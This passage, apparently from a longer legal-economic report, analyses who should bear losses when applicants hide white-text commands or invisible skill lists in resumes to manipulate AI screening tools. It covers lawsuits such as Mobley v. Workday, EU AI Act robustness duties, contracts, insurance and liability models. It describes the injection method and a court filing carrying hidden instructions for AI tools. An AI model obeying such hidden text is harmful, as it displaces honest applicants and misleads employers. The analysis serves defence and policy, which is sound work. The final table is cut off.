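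Paradox.ai could have prevented all of this by closing an unused account. In February 2019 it announced that it had passed two security audits, including one for a SOC 2 report. Its annual penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, had not detected the account. The company told Krebs that at the time of the 2019 audits it did not hold contractors to its own security standards, but that it has since begun to. Krebs also found that malware had stolen passwords from a Paradox.ai developer in June 2025, including some for the accounts of other large employers. Paradox.ai said few of the passwords still worked.

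The buyer could demand a fix within hours, but the applicants whose details were exposed could neither inspect the product nor switch to another. Honest applicants displaced by hidden text are in the same position. But a data exposure can be counted, because the records were numbered and Paradox.ai could check its logs and report how many chats the researchers had opened.

### The cases that nobody sees

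Every incident of hidden text in this record came to light because authors left prompts in public manuscripts, reviewers pasted a model's output without reading it, or recruiters happened to change the colour of a font. A more careful author could hide text in the version that goes to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper. Conference submissions are mostly private, so a search like Lin's can't find these prompts. The conferences could find them, and Statmodeling called on NeurIPS and ICML to search their own submissions.

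None of these cases comes from university admissions. A lack of public cases there would not show that applicants are honest, because an admissions office may not check for hidden text, or may find white text in a personal statement and reject the applicant without telling anyone.

The applicants who lost out are even harder to trace. When the psychology graduate got her six interviews, each employer may have passed over someone else, but no file records who that was. Anyone passed over would have received the same rejection as everyone else, or heard nothing. Even an employer that discovered the hidden text would have to rescore all the old applications without it, using the same model and settings, to find out who would have been next.

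## Law and contracts: who must compensate a screened person

Suppose the payroll clerk from the earlier example, who loses $15,000 in pay while she looks for another job, would have been one of the three applicants the employer interviews based on its screening tool's scores. The tool has no defence against hidden text, and a rival who hides some in his resume takes her place. In the United States she would probably get nothing from the rival, the employer, the vendor or the model provider, even if she could prove all of this. In the European Union her chances depend on the country, and the EU's new laws on AI and defective products do little to improve them.

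### What she lost, and what she would have to prove

The $15,000 is what she would have earned in the job. But she lost an interview, which would have given her only a chance of getting the job. If the employer was equally likely to hire any of the three people it interviewed, that chance was worth a third of $15,000, or $5,000.

An American court might value the lost chance at zero. A plaintiff usually has to show that she would more likely than not have avoided the loss if the defendant had behaved properly, and a one-in-three chance falls short. English judges were more generous in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911). A theatre manager had promised acting jobs to 12 of the 50 finalists in a beauty contest, and one finalist missed her interview because he hadn't given her proper notice. She couldn't prove that she would have won, but the Court of Appeal let her keep the £100 that a jury had awarded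 for the lost chance. Some American judges have valued lost chances in the same way in discrimination cases. The finalist had a much stronger claim than the payroll clerk, however, because she had a contract with the manager. Employers rarely promise applicants anything about how they will screen them.

The clerk also has to show that the rival's file contained hidden text, that the text raised his score, and that she was next in line. She has only a rejection email, while the employer has the resumes and scores, and the vendor knows how the tool reads files and whether it checks for hidden text.

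### Why negligence law seldom helps a stranger

Her most natural claim against the vendor is negligence. To win, she would have to prove that the vendor owed her a duty of care, that its conduct fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused a loss the law recognises. She has a good argument that the vendor's conduct fell below that standard, because hireEZ's cheaper detector costs about a hundredth of a cent per resume to run, but she would have difficulty proving that the vendor owed her a duty.

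American courts rarely let people sue a stranger whose carelessness cost them money but did not injure them or damage their property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. If a careless driver blocks a bridge, thousands of people may miss work, sales and flights, and if they could all sue, the driver could owe far more than anyone could pay or insure. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case in which a lender had relied on a careless audit of another company.

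The clerk could reply that her case is different because a vendor knows its tool will affect applicants, and a stolen interview harms one identifiable person rather than much of a city. California, where several screening vendors are based, does allow exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), its Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a builder whose delays had kept it from trading, although the builder's contract was with the restaurant's landlord. But in 2019 the same court refused to let businesses near Los Angeles recover income they lost when a gas leak drove their customers away, explaining that the exception is for people whom a transaction was meant to benefit. The landlord had ordered the building work partly to benefit the restaurant, whereas an employer buys a screening tool for its own benefit. A court would have to stretch the exception to include the clerk, who is the person the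 tool judges.

Product liability law has much the same limit, since it mainly covers injuries and property damage. The law firm Foley & Lardner considers it unclear whether a company that fails to test a model against prompt injection would be liable for negligence, for a defective product, or only under laws that legislators have yet to introduce.

Suing the employer for negligence would be no easier. A private employer in the United States can generally reject the best applicant for a poor reason, or for no reason, unless the law forbids that reason. No general rule forbids relying on an easily fooled tool, even though that is a poor reason to reject someone.

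The rival behaved worst, but he lied to the employer, not to the clerk. She could sue him for wrongfully interfering with her prospects, and two California cases suggest how a court might respond. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), an agent lost a commission of more than $30 million when a competing bidder allegedly won a military contract through bribery, and the state's Supreme Court let the claim proceed. In *Roy Allan Slurry Seal v. American Asphalt South* (2017), the losing bidders for public roadworks accused the winner of underpaying its workers to keep its price low. The court rejected their claim because they had no existing relationship with the public bodies, only a hope of one. An applicant who has never dealt with the employer looks more like the roadworks bidders. The clerk would also have to identify the rival, who may have little money.

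Courts can punish people who hide instructions to AI tools in court filings. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* describes a Brazilian court that fined two lawyers for a petition containing white text that told the court's AI tools not to challenge it. The judges had power over the lawyers appearing before them. An employer can reject an applicant who hides instructions in an application, but it can't fine him and has no obligation to tell the people he displaced.

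### Discrimination law and *Mobley v. Workday*

Discrimination law is the main exception to an employer's freedom to make poor hiring decisions, and applicants are already using it against a vendor. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells widely used recruiting software, in federal court in California. He and applicants who have since joined the suit allege that Workday's tools screened people out because of race, sex, age or disability. They rely largely on disparate impact, a doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even without proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

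In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday proceed, accepting that a vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants could join. Workday argued that its customers and their applicants differed too much for a collective action, but she answered that the applicants shared an injury because each had been "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). People aged 40 and over had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026).

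On June 22, 2026 the judge rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to narrow the case. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not cover people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. She held that it could, because the company allegedly designed and ran its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under this law a vendor is directly liable for the regulated work it does for an employer, whether or not the employer is liable. The judge also kept a claim that the software can detect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

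Workday calls the allegations false. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said its technology considers only job qualifications and makes no hiring decisions. In July the judge refused to let the company file an early appeal over whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may argue, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

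None of the claims is based on poor security. The phrase about equal footing closely describes the payroll clerk's loss, but the law protects that footing only against discrimination. A rival who gets ahead of her by cheating takes it away regardless of her age, race or sex.

The clerk could try to connect the two by showing that hidden text helps one group more than another. Suppose 200 people under 40 and 200 older people apply, and a tool would select 40 from each group. Suppose also that 1% of all applicants, or four people, hide text, and that all four are under 40, succeed, and displace two people from each group. The tool now selects 42 younger and 38 older people, so the older group's selection rate is about 90% of the younger group's. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, and nine or ten young applicants would have to hide text successfully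 to push the ratio that low. These assumptions already favour the clerk, since nobody has shown that young applicants hide text more often. An unprotected tool is therefore unlikely to produce a strong discrimination case at the rates Zhang and colleagues measured.

The federal government also now opposes the disparate impact doctrine. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memorandum that existing federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main law against employment discrimination. In September, 14 state attorneys general replied that the doctrine remains lawful and they would enforce it. The memorandum doesn't bind the judge in a private lawsuit, but applicants can expect less help from federal agencies.

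*Mobley* also shows that evidence can be hard to get from a vendor. The plaintiffs wanted Workday's data about the applicants its customers had screened. Workday's contract provides that the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content", and the court concluded that Workday did not have enough control over the data to be required to hand it over. The court also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice.

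A vendor could arrange its prompt-injection tests in the same way. If its lawyers commissioned the tests to advise on legal risk, the payroll clerk might never learn that the tests had revealed the weakness that kept her from getting the interview. She could still ask the employer for the resumes and hire an expert to test the tool, but that would cost far more than $5,000. Lawsuits over hiring software remain rare. Experts cited by Claims Journal say this is because many applicants don't know when an employer is using AI and because suing over new technology is complicated.

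### Credit-reporting law and the case against Eightfold

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring-software company Eightfold AI on different grounds. Both are experienced project managers who had applied to companies such as PayPal and Microsoft and received no interviews. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* argues that Eightfold acts as a consumer reporting agency, like a firm that sells credit reports or background checks, because it gathers information about applicants and sells employers a score from 0 to 5. The complaint doesn't claim that the software is biased.

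If that is right, long-standing rules apply. The employer must tell the applicant about the report and get her permission to obtain it. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy and a chance to correct mistakes. The reporting agency must get the employer's assurance that it will follow these rules, and the complaint says Eightfold never got that assurance.

The remedies would appeal to someone with a small loss. The federal act provides $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, with no need to prove the amount lost. A similar California law provides the applicant's actual loss or $10,000, whichever is greater, but the $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions. The National Law Review points out that the plaintiffs need only show that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the required procedures.

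Eightfold denies the allegations. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the act "has nothing to say about software that analyzes information consumers provide", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The case had by then moved from state to federal court and was still at the pleading stage on April 29, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In October, Mills still treated the central question as undecided.

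Whether the act covers a tool may depend on where the tool gets its data. The complaint says that Eightfold adds information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub and compares applicants with a vast store of data on other people's careers. It cites 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, that a company might be covered if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the report. The agency withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* notes that this did not change the act itself. Talent Fit, which uses only the resume from the application, would be harder to bring under the act than the software the complaint describes.

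This case doesn't rest on poor security either. The complaint does mention a duty closer to security, to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of the information in a report. But the formal claims concern missing assurances, notices and safeguards on who may use the reports, and none concerns hidden text.

The accuracy duty would also fit the payroll clerk's case poorly, because it protects the person whom a report describes. Her own report may have been correct, while the false skills were in the report on her rival, who has no reason to complain. She would have a better argument if the tool ranked applicants against each other, as the complaint says Eightfold's does, because a report that ranked her fourth when she should have been third would contain an error about her. No court appears to have ruled on that argument, and she would first have to show that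 the vendor was a consumer reporting agency.

A student or scientist would have less protection than a job applicant under either kind of law. Universities must not discriminate, but credit-reporting law's special rules on notices and corrections apply to employment. An author who loses a place at a conference to a paper with hidden praise has not applied for a job and usually has no contract that promises a fair review.

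### State and city rules on AI in hiring

Several American states and cities have passed rules for hiring tools. They are mostly about discrimination and disclosure.

| Place | Main rule | What it could give the payroll clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | The 2024 AI Act requires reasonable care to avoid discrimination by AI in important decisions; a court halted its enforcement in April 2026 | No damages, because only the attorney general could enforce it |
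| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers must tell people when they use AI in hiring and must not use it in a way that discriminates | Damages for discrimination |
| California | Since October 2025, regulations apply discrimination law to automated hiring decisions and require employers to keep the data for four years | Damages for discrimination, and possibly evidence |
| New York City | Employers need a yearly bias audit and must notify candidates | Notice that a tool is in use; fines go to the city |

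Colorado's act attracted the most attention because it was the broadest. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, and K&L Gates' *Navigating the AI Employment Landscape in 2026* (2026) advised employers to document their risk assessments and ensure meaningful human review. On April 27, in a case brought by Elon Musk's xAI, a federal court barred the state from enforcing the act until the court could rule on a longer-lasting injunction, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. Even if the act had taken effect as written, the clerk could only have complained to the attorney general. Failing to check for hidden text is also not in itself discrimination.

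New York City's rules may now have more force. Mills reports that officials have investigated employers on their own initiative since January 2026 and issued the first real fines. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. An employer could be fined for not publishing a bias audit, yet still have no duty to check whether white text fools its tool.

California's record-keeping rule might help a screened applicant the most. If the employer has kept the scores and resumes, an expert could remove the hidden text and rescore the applications. The applicant's lawyer would still need a valid claim before demanding the records.

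### The European duty to resist manipulation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses the vendor's failure more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the vendor must prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

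Hidden commands in a resume fit this wording well. The employer invited the applicant to submit the file but did not authorise him to alter the score, so he is arguably an unauthorised third party, though a vendor might dispute that. Hidden lists of skills are a harder case because the model correctly reads false information, so the vendor could say that the applicant lied and the system worked. The best answer is that the weakness lies in the converter, which passes the model text that a recruiter can't see. If so, a tool that never compares the page with the extracted text would have trouble meeting Article 15, at least once the method of checking is cheap and public. Article 15 requires appropriate measures, so a single successful injection would not prove a breach.

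The act classes software as high-risk if it is meant for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding admission to education or grading students. Systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile people. That exemption would be hard to claim for a tool that scores applicants on their skills and experience. Scientific peer review is not on the list, so Article 15 does not apply to a conference's reviewing tool.

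Vendors were due to comply with these rules from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed the date to December 2, 2027 for hiring and education tools. Tools already on the market by that date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. If the payroll clerk had applied to an employer in Paris or Berlin in late 2026, the vendor would not yet have had this duty.

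Once the duty applies, regulators can fine a vendor that breaks it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That could give vendors a much stronger reason to build a detector than the fear of losing a customer, but the fines go into public funds. Under the act, the clerk can complain to a regulator, and she has a right to an explanation from the employer when a high-risk system has played a part in a decision that seriously affects her, but the act gives her no right to compensation.

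### Defective software and lost opportunities

The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides compensation and treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and the court can consider a product's cybersecurity when deciding whether it is defective. A judge can also order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

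These provisions would solve many of the payroll clerk's problems, but her loss does not count as damage. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. The legislators considered cases like hers and left them out. According to a recital, an explanatory note at the start of the directive, "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" do not trigger liability by themselves.

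If losing the opportunity made her clinically depressed, she could try to claim for the illness and any resulting loss of earnings. She would have to prove that missing the interview caused the illness, and she still could not recover the $5,000 value of the lost chance of a job on its own.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

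That leaves national law, which varies widely. In France, anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, including financial losses. French courts compensate a lost chance in proportion to its size, so a clerk who lost a one-in-three chance of a job could plausibly claim a third of the lost pay from a careless vendor, if she had good evidence. Germany's basic negligence rule doesn't cover purely financial loss, but people can claim if the defendant broke a law meant to protect them. Whether Article 15 is such a law is an open question, and nobody could rely on it before the duty begins.

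A screened person might also have a claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to compensation for losses caused by a breach of it and restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case against the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a screening vendor. If the employer rejected the clerk automatically without the safeguards the regulation requires, she might have a claim, whether or not anyone had injected text. She can also request her own data, including her score, but she has no comparable right to see her rival's resume, which contains the evidence she needs.

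### How contracts divide the loss

Contracts between the companies involved set in advance who pays when something goes wrong. A disclaimer is a statement that the seller does not promise a certain quality. A liability cap limits how much the seller will pay. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims.

According to the blog secureagentics, Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for deciding whether the model's output suits the customer's purpose. The customer also indemnifies Anthropic against claims that arise from the customer's use of the output. The blog describes OpenAI's terms as comparable. When a screening tool uses one of these models, the provider's customer is normally the tool's vendor. If the payroll clerk sued the model provider because its model had obeyed a command in a resume, the provider could therefore try to recover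 its costs from the vendor.

The vendor can in turn limit its liability to the employer. According to the Mondaq article, 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, often at a monthly subscription fee, and only 17% promise regulatory compliance. These figures cover AI vendors in general and may not hold for vendors of screening tools.

Suppose an employer pays a vendor $12,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one month's fees. The clerk sues the employer and, against the odds, wins $5,000. The employer also spends $40,000 on lawyers, so the dispute costs it $45,000. Even if the vendor admits its tool was at fault, it owes the employer at most $1,000, and the model provider owes nothing. Without the cap, the vendor might have had to pay the full $45,000, which would be a good reason to install a detector.

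None of these clauses changes what the clerk receives. She signed neither contract, so she can't enforce the promises in either, and a cap agreed between the two companies can't reduce any claim she has directly against the vendor. The second point could matter a great deal in *Mobley*, where the plaintiffs are suing the vendor itself. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* predicts that the case will raise the risk of indemnity disputes between vendors and employers over who should ultimately pay a judgment.

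Employers could bargain for better terms. Mintz advises them to ask vendors how they detect hidden text, and a large employer could insist that the vendor promise this detection in the contract. The vendor would then owe the employer money if it had no working detector. The two companies could also promise a displaced applicant a fresh assessment or a fixed payment, and agree that the applicant may enforce that promise. An employer has little reason to pay extra for that, because the main benefit would go to people it didn't hire.

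### Insurance

Liability insurance can pay a company's legal bills and any damages, but only when somebody has a claim against the company. If the vendor owes the payroll clerk nothing, its policy won't compensate her. If the law started to recognise losses like hers, insurers might decline to cover them.

Some insurers already have wording that excludes AI claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy terms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. These exclusions matter little here, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. It wrote this for several kinds of policy, including the professional liability cover that a software vendor would claim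 on if its faulty product cost someone money.

An employer would more likely rely on employment practices insurance, which covers claims such as discrimination in hiring. That policy might pay if the clerk could show that the tool disadvantaged older applicants. It would not help her if the tool's only fault was that her rival could fool it.

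## Economic models of who should be liable

Under current law, the payroll clerk who loses an interview to hidden text usually bears the loss herself, although she could not have prevented it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, which minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

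### Who can stop hidden text most cheaply

The applicant who injects the text has the cheapest precaution of all, which is to leave it out.

Which company should be liable depends partly on the kind of injection. The model provider can train a model to ignore commands hidden in documents, which protects thousands of tools at once. It can do little about a hidden list of skills, because the model usually receives only the extracted text, which doesn't show what was hidden. The tool's vendor can catch both kinds by comparing the visible page with the extracted text, at a running cost of about two cents per 200 resumes.

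The buyer can run a similar check by hand. Hidden text changes the outcome only if it gets somebody an interview, so a recruiter could check just the ten top-ranked resumes. At two minutes each and $30 an hour, that costs $10 per job. The vendor's check is about 500 times cheaper to run, but someone has to build the detector first. If that costs $300,000, as in the earlier example, the vendor becomes the cheaper party only after its customers have filled about 30,000 jobs. If the vendor can spend $20,000 adapting the code that Zhang and colleagues published, the figure falls to about 2,000 jobs. A large vendor is almost certainly the cheapest avoider among the companies, but a small specialist may not be.

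In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test as which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. This version supports vendor liability more clearly, because the buyer can't see the converter and seldom knows how often applicants hide text.

### Why suing the injector seldom works

Injectors would have a good reason to stop if they expected to pay for their rivals' losses, but most escape notice and the rest may have little money. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan treat these as separate problems with different effects on behaviour. A disappearing defendant avoids liability some of the time, which reduces the expected payment in proportion, while a judgment-proof defendant can't pay more than they own.

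A court could in principle make up for rare detection by raising damages. If an injector costs a rival $5,000 and has a one-in-fifty chance of having to pay, damages of $250,000 would make the expected payment equal to the harm. But if the injector has only $2,000, the rival can collect no more than that, and the expected payment falls to $40.

Lawmakers sometimes deal with judgment-proof defendants by requiring people to have a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance before they do something risky. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such rules can make people more careful but can also shut out those with few assets. That objection rules out these requirements for job applicants, since nobody should need savings or insurance to apply for a job.

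The incentive to take care is weaker for vendors, some of which could also owe more in damages than they own. According to Shavell, compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. An insurer could test a screening tool and charge less for one that catches hidden text. If it didn't test, the policy would weaken the vendor's incentive by covering the damages it owes.

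Non-monetary penalties are better suited to applicants who inject prompts, because an employer can withdraw an offer or refuse future applications even if the applicant couldn't pay damages. But these penalties still depend on the vendor or the buyer finding the injected text.

### Makers, customers and bystanders

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) asked whether the maker of a dangerous product, such as a gun, car or lawnmower, should pay when a customer harms a bystander with it. With a screening tool, the vendor is the maker, the employer is the customer and the displaced applicant is the bystander.

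In their model, the maker spends x on making each unit safe, and the customer spends y on using it carefully. The probability of an injury is π(x, y), which falls as either of them spends more. If an injury costs the bystander d, the total cost of precautions and expected harm is

x + y + π(x, y)d

for each unit. Customers who can pay for all the harm they cause should bear it alone. They will then use the product carefully, pay extra for a safer one, and buy it only if its benefits exceed its full cost. Makers will supply the safety that customers want, even though the makers themselves owe the bystander nothing.

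Hay and Spier found that if customers can't pay in full for the harm they cause, they should pay what they can and the maker should cover the rest. Customers will still be too careless, but the maker will have the right incentive to build a safer product, and the price will reflect the harm.

Most employers could afford to pay the clerk $5,000, but they are unlikely to be held responsible, so the first result doesn't fit them well. Hay and Spier add that results similar to those for poor customers hold when customers have plenty of money but a low probability of being held responsible. This supports making vendors pay for the harm that employers escape paying for. Making vendors pay helps only if they are easier to hold responsible than employers. They might be, because a regulator can test one vendor's tool more easily than it can investigate hundreds of employers.

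The model assumes that customers can see how safe the product is, which employers buying a screening tool usually can't.

Making the vendor pay can also drive away the most careful customers. Suppose 50 careful employers each cause $100 of expected harm a year with a tool, and 50 careless ones each cause $1,000. A vendor that has to cover all the harm and can't tell them apart will add the average, $550, to everyone's price. If 20 of the careful employers then stop using the tool, the average rises to about $660, and more of them may leave. Hay and Spier show that when the safer customers are more sensitive to price, holding the maker liable can be worse than not holding it liable at all. A screening vendor may be able to avoid this problem by recording whether recruiters open the original files and offering a discount to those who do.

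### Checking the tool or improving it

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, studied what happens when the customer can't see the quality of an AI system. The customer is an expert, such as a doctor, who uses the system to choose between a safe action and a risky one that might harm a third party. The system either gives the right answer or hallucinates, in which case its answer is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the answer. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but only the developer knows how much it has spent.

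If the expert, whom the economists call the operator, is liable for the harm, she checks whenever checking is worth the cost. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it can't charge more for an improvement that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the operator may check too little because the developer will pay for her mistakes.

One of the paper's numerical examples shows how large this effect can be. The risky action is worth 4 to the operator. Conditions are bad with probability 0.3, and the action then causes harm of 20 to the third party and a reputational loss of 4 to the operator. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. The paper's formulas imply that a liable operator will check a recommendation to take the risk if the system is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Below that range she plays safe, and above it she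 follows the recommendation without checking. If the developer is liable instead, the operator never checks.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads to worthwhile checking. Once the technology is accurate enough, checking is no longer worthwhile, and developer liability is always better because it still encourages improvement. But if everyone can see how accurate the system is, operator liability alone produces the right amount of both checking and investment, because the developer can charge for accuracy.

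For screening tools, the employer is the operator and the vendor is the developer. If employers could compare published test results, this model would support making employers liable. Without such results, the case for vendor liability is stronger, particularly because the vendor can check so cheaply. The current situation is closest to the model's case of no liability, which combines the weaknesses of both rules. The developer has no reason to invest, and the operator checks only to protect its reputation, which hardly suffers from an injection that nobody discovers.

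The model also suggests that relying too heavily on recruiters is risky, because a developer that expects operators to catch more mistakes may spend less on preventing them.

These results apply only partly to prompt injection. The model treats hallucinations as random, but applicants choose their text to raise a score and can change it when a defence improves. The model also assumes that checking never raises a false alarm and that the safe action harms nobody. In hiring, rejecting an applicant may be safe for the employer, but it denies the applicant the job. Both companies in the model can pay in full and victims receive full compensation, but the payroll clerk would probably receive nothing.

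### Adding the model provider

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines a supply chain in which one model provider serves several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. In the model, a firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

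where k and n are the amounts of safety data that the firm and the provider collect. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for the firm's particular task. The number b reflects how much safety failures cost the firm, β determines how quickly more data reduces them, and a is the cost that remains however much data there is.

Each firm has a target level of protection. If the provider supplies part of it, the firm supplies only the remainder. For example, if the target is 100 and the provider's contribution rises from 30 to 50, the firm cuts its own from 70 to 50, and the total doesn't change. The tool would become safer only if the provider contributed more than 100.

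If a vendor reads that a new language model resists injection well and decides not to build a detector, its resume tool could end up less safe than before, because only the detector catches hidden lists of skills. In Tsoy's economic model, skipping the detector would do no harm, because the language model's built-in resistance and the detector are interchangeable.

Tsoy found that competition usually leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. The provider may invest too little, since its fees capture only part of the benefit its work brings the firms. The first finding gives little reassurance about screening, because it depends on firms paying for their own failures. If β is 1, a firm's target is proportional to the square root of b, so a vendor that bears 1% of the cost of its failures would aim for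 a tenth as much protection as one that bears all of it.

Moving liability from the firms to the provider may not help either. If a regulator only splits the existing liability between them, the provider raises its fees to cover its share, and nobody's investment or profit changes. Adding new liability can increase investment, but it also reduces the profits that fund that investment. For the payroll clerk, whose loss none of the companies currently bears, this suggests that making them liable at all matters more than how they divide the liability.

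Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider companies that bear only a share, ϑ, of the harm their AI systems do. In their formula, a company keeps checking the system's work until the cost of a little more checking equals ϑ times the benefit of that extra checking to society. If each extra check costs steadily more than the last and brings the same benefit, a company that bears a tenth of the harm does a tenth of the ideal amount of checking. As ϑ approaches zero, so does the amount of checking. Catalini and colleagues expect a lemons market to follow.

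They also point out that checking produces tools and knowledge that other companies can use, as happened when Zhang and colleagues published their detectors. They describe this part of their theory as a sketch. The formula probably understates the problem because it includes, in each company's incentive, the full effect of its effort on the whole economy's ability to check, although no single company would make a noticeable difference in a market with countless companies.

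Their wider argument fits screening less well. They expect checking to become the main limit on the use of AI because it takes scarce expert time. Judging whether a candidate will be good at the job takes such time, but finding hidden white text costs a hundredth of a cent. The lack of a detector is therefore better evidence of weak incentives or ignorance than of a shortage of experts.

### Comparing the remedies

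| Remedy | Who pays first | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor liability | Vendor | Applicants can't prove their cases, or a small vendor can't pay |
| Buyer liability | Employer, university or conference | Buyers can't recognise a better tool, so vendors gain little by building one |
| Mandatory testing | Vendor | Vendors prepare only for the attacks in the test, and small ones may leave the market |
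| Published test results | Whoever runs the tests | Buyers choose the protection that suits them and ignore the harm to applicants |
| Defences built into the model | Model provider | They miss hidden lists of skills, and vendors do less themselves |
| Right to human reconsideration | Buyer | The reviewer sees only the displaced applicant's file, which contains no mistake |

A liable vendor may pass the cost on by raising its prices, and a liable model provider may do so by raising its fees. Only the two forms of liability would give the payroll clerk any money, though the other options might prevent her loss or reverse the decision.

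Buyer liability works better when combined with published test results. The results let employers recognise a better tool, and liability gives them a reason to choose one that protects applicants. Both together would still fail if applicants could hardly ever trace a lost interview to hidden text, because employers would then expect to pay almost nothing in damages.

Mandatory testing doesn't require a victim to come forward. De Chiara and colleagues note that rules set in advance may be necessary when one party can't pay for the harm. But Tsoy found that a minimum standard has no effect if firms already exceed it, and that one that is too strict may lead them to give up the technology. Those results assume perfect enforcement, and New York City's experience with bias audits gives little reason to expect that.

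Testing also has a fixed cost, which is hardest on vendors with few customers. Regulators could reduce it by supplying a shared set of test resumes and changing the set regularly, so that vendors couldn't prepare for particular examples. A subsidy would also help small vendors, though taxpayers would pay for it.

Human reconsideration is better at correcting a defence's mistakes than at undoing an injection. If a tool rejects someone because of a stray watermark, a recruiter who opens the file can see that the text is harmless. But if skills hidden in a rival's resume have pushed the clerk from third place to fourth, her own score is correct, so a recruiter who reads only her resume will probably confirm the result. To help her, the employer would have to check the three resumes ranked above hers for hidden text and rescore any altered ones without it before filling the job.

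The cost of reviews depends on how many applicants request them. If 20 of 200 applicants request a ten-minute review, the employer spends a little over three hours, or $100 at $30 an hour. If all 190 who weren't offered an interview request one, it spends almost 32 hours, or $950. An employer facing the higher cost might approve the tool's decisions without really reading the files.

### Why a rule must count both errors

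A vendor that had to pay for every successful injection, but not for honest people its defence turned away, would have a reason to make the defence as strict as possible. Being stricter costs the vendor almost nothing. Its customers might complain about losing good candidates, but an employer with plenty of applicants may not notice.

These figures combine results from earlier sections to show the effect. They assume that ten of 1,000 applicants inject text and that each successful injection costs a rival $5,000. The detector finds 94% of hidden text and removes it before the model scores the resume. The strict defence is the combination of a prompt rule and training that Mu and colleagues tested. In the last column, the vendor also pays $100 for every honest applicant who loses a match label. This amount is low because many of those applicants would not have got an interview anyway.

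| Defence | Successful injections | Honest applicants who lose a label | Vendor pays for injections only | Vendor pays for both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 0 | $21,100 | $21,100 |
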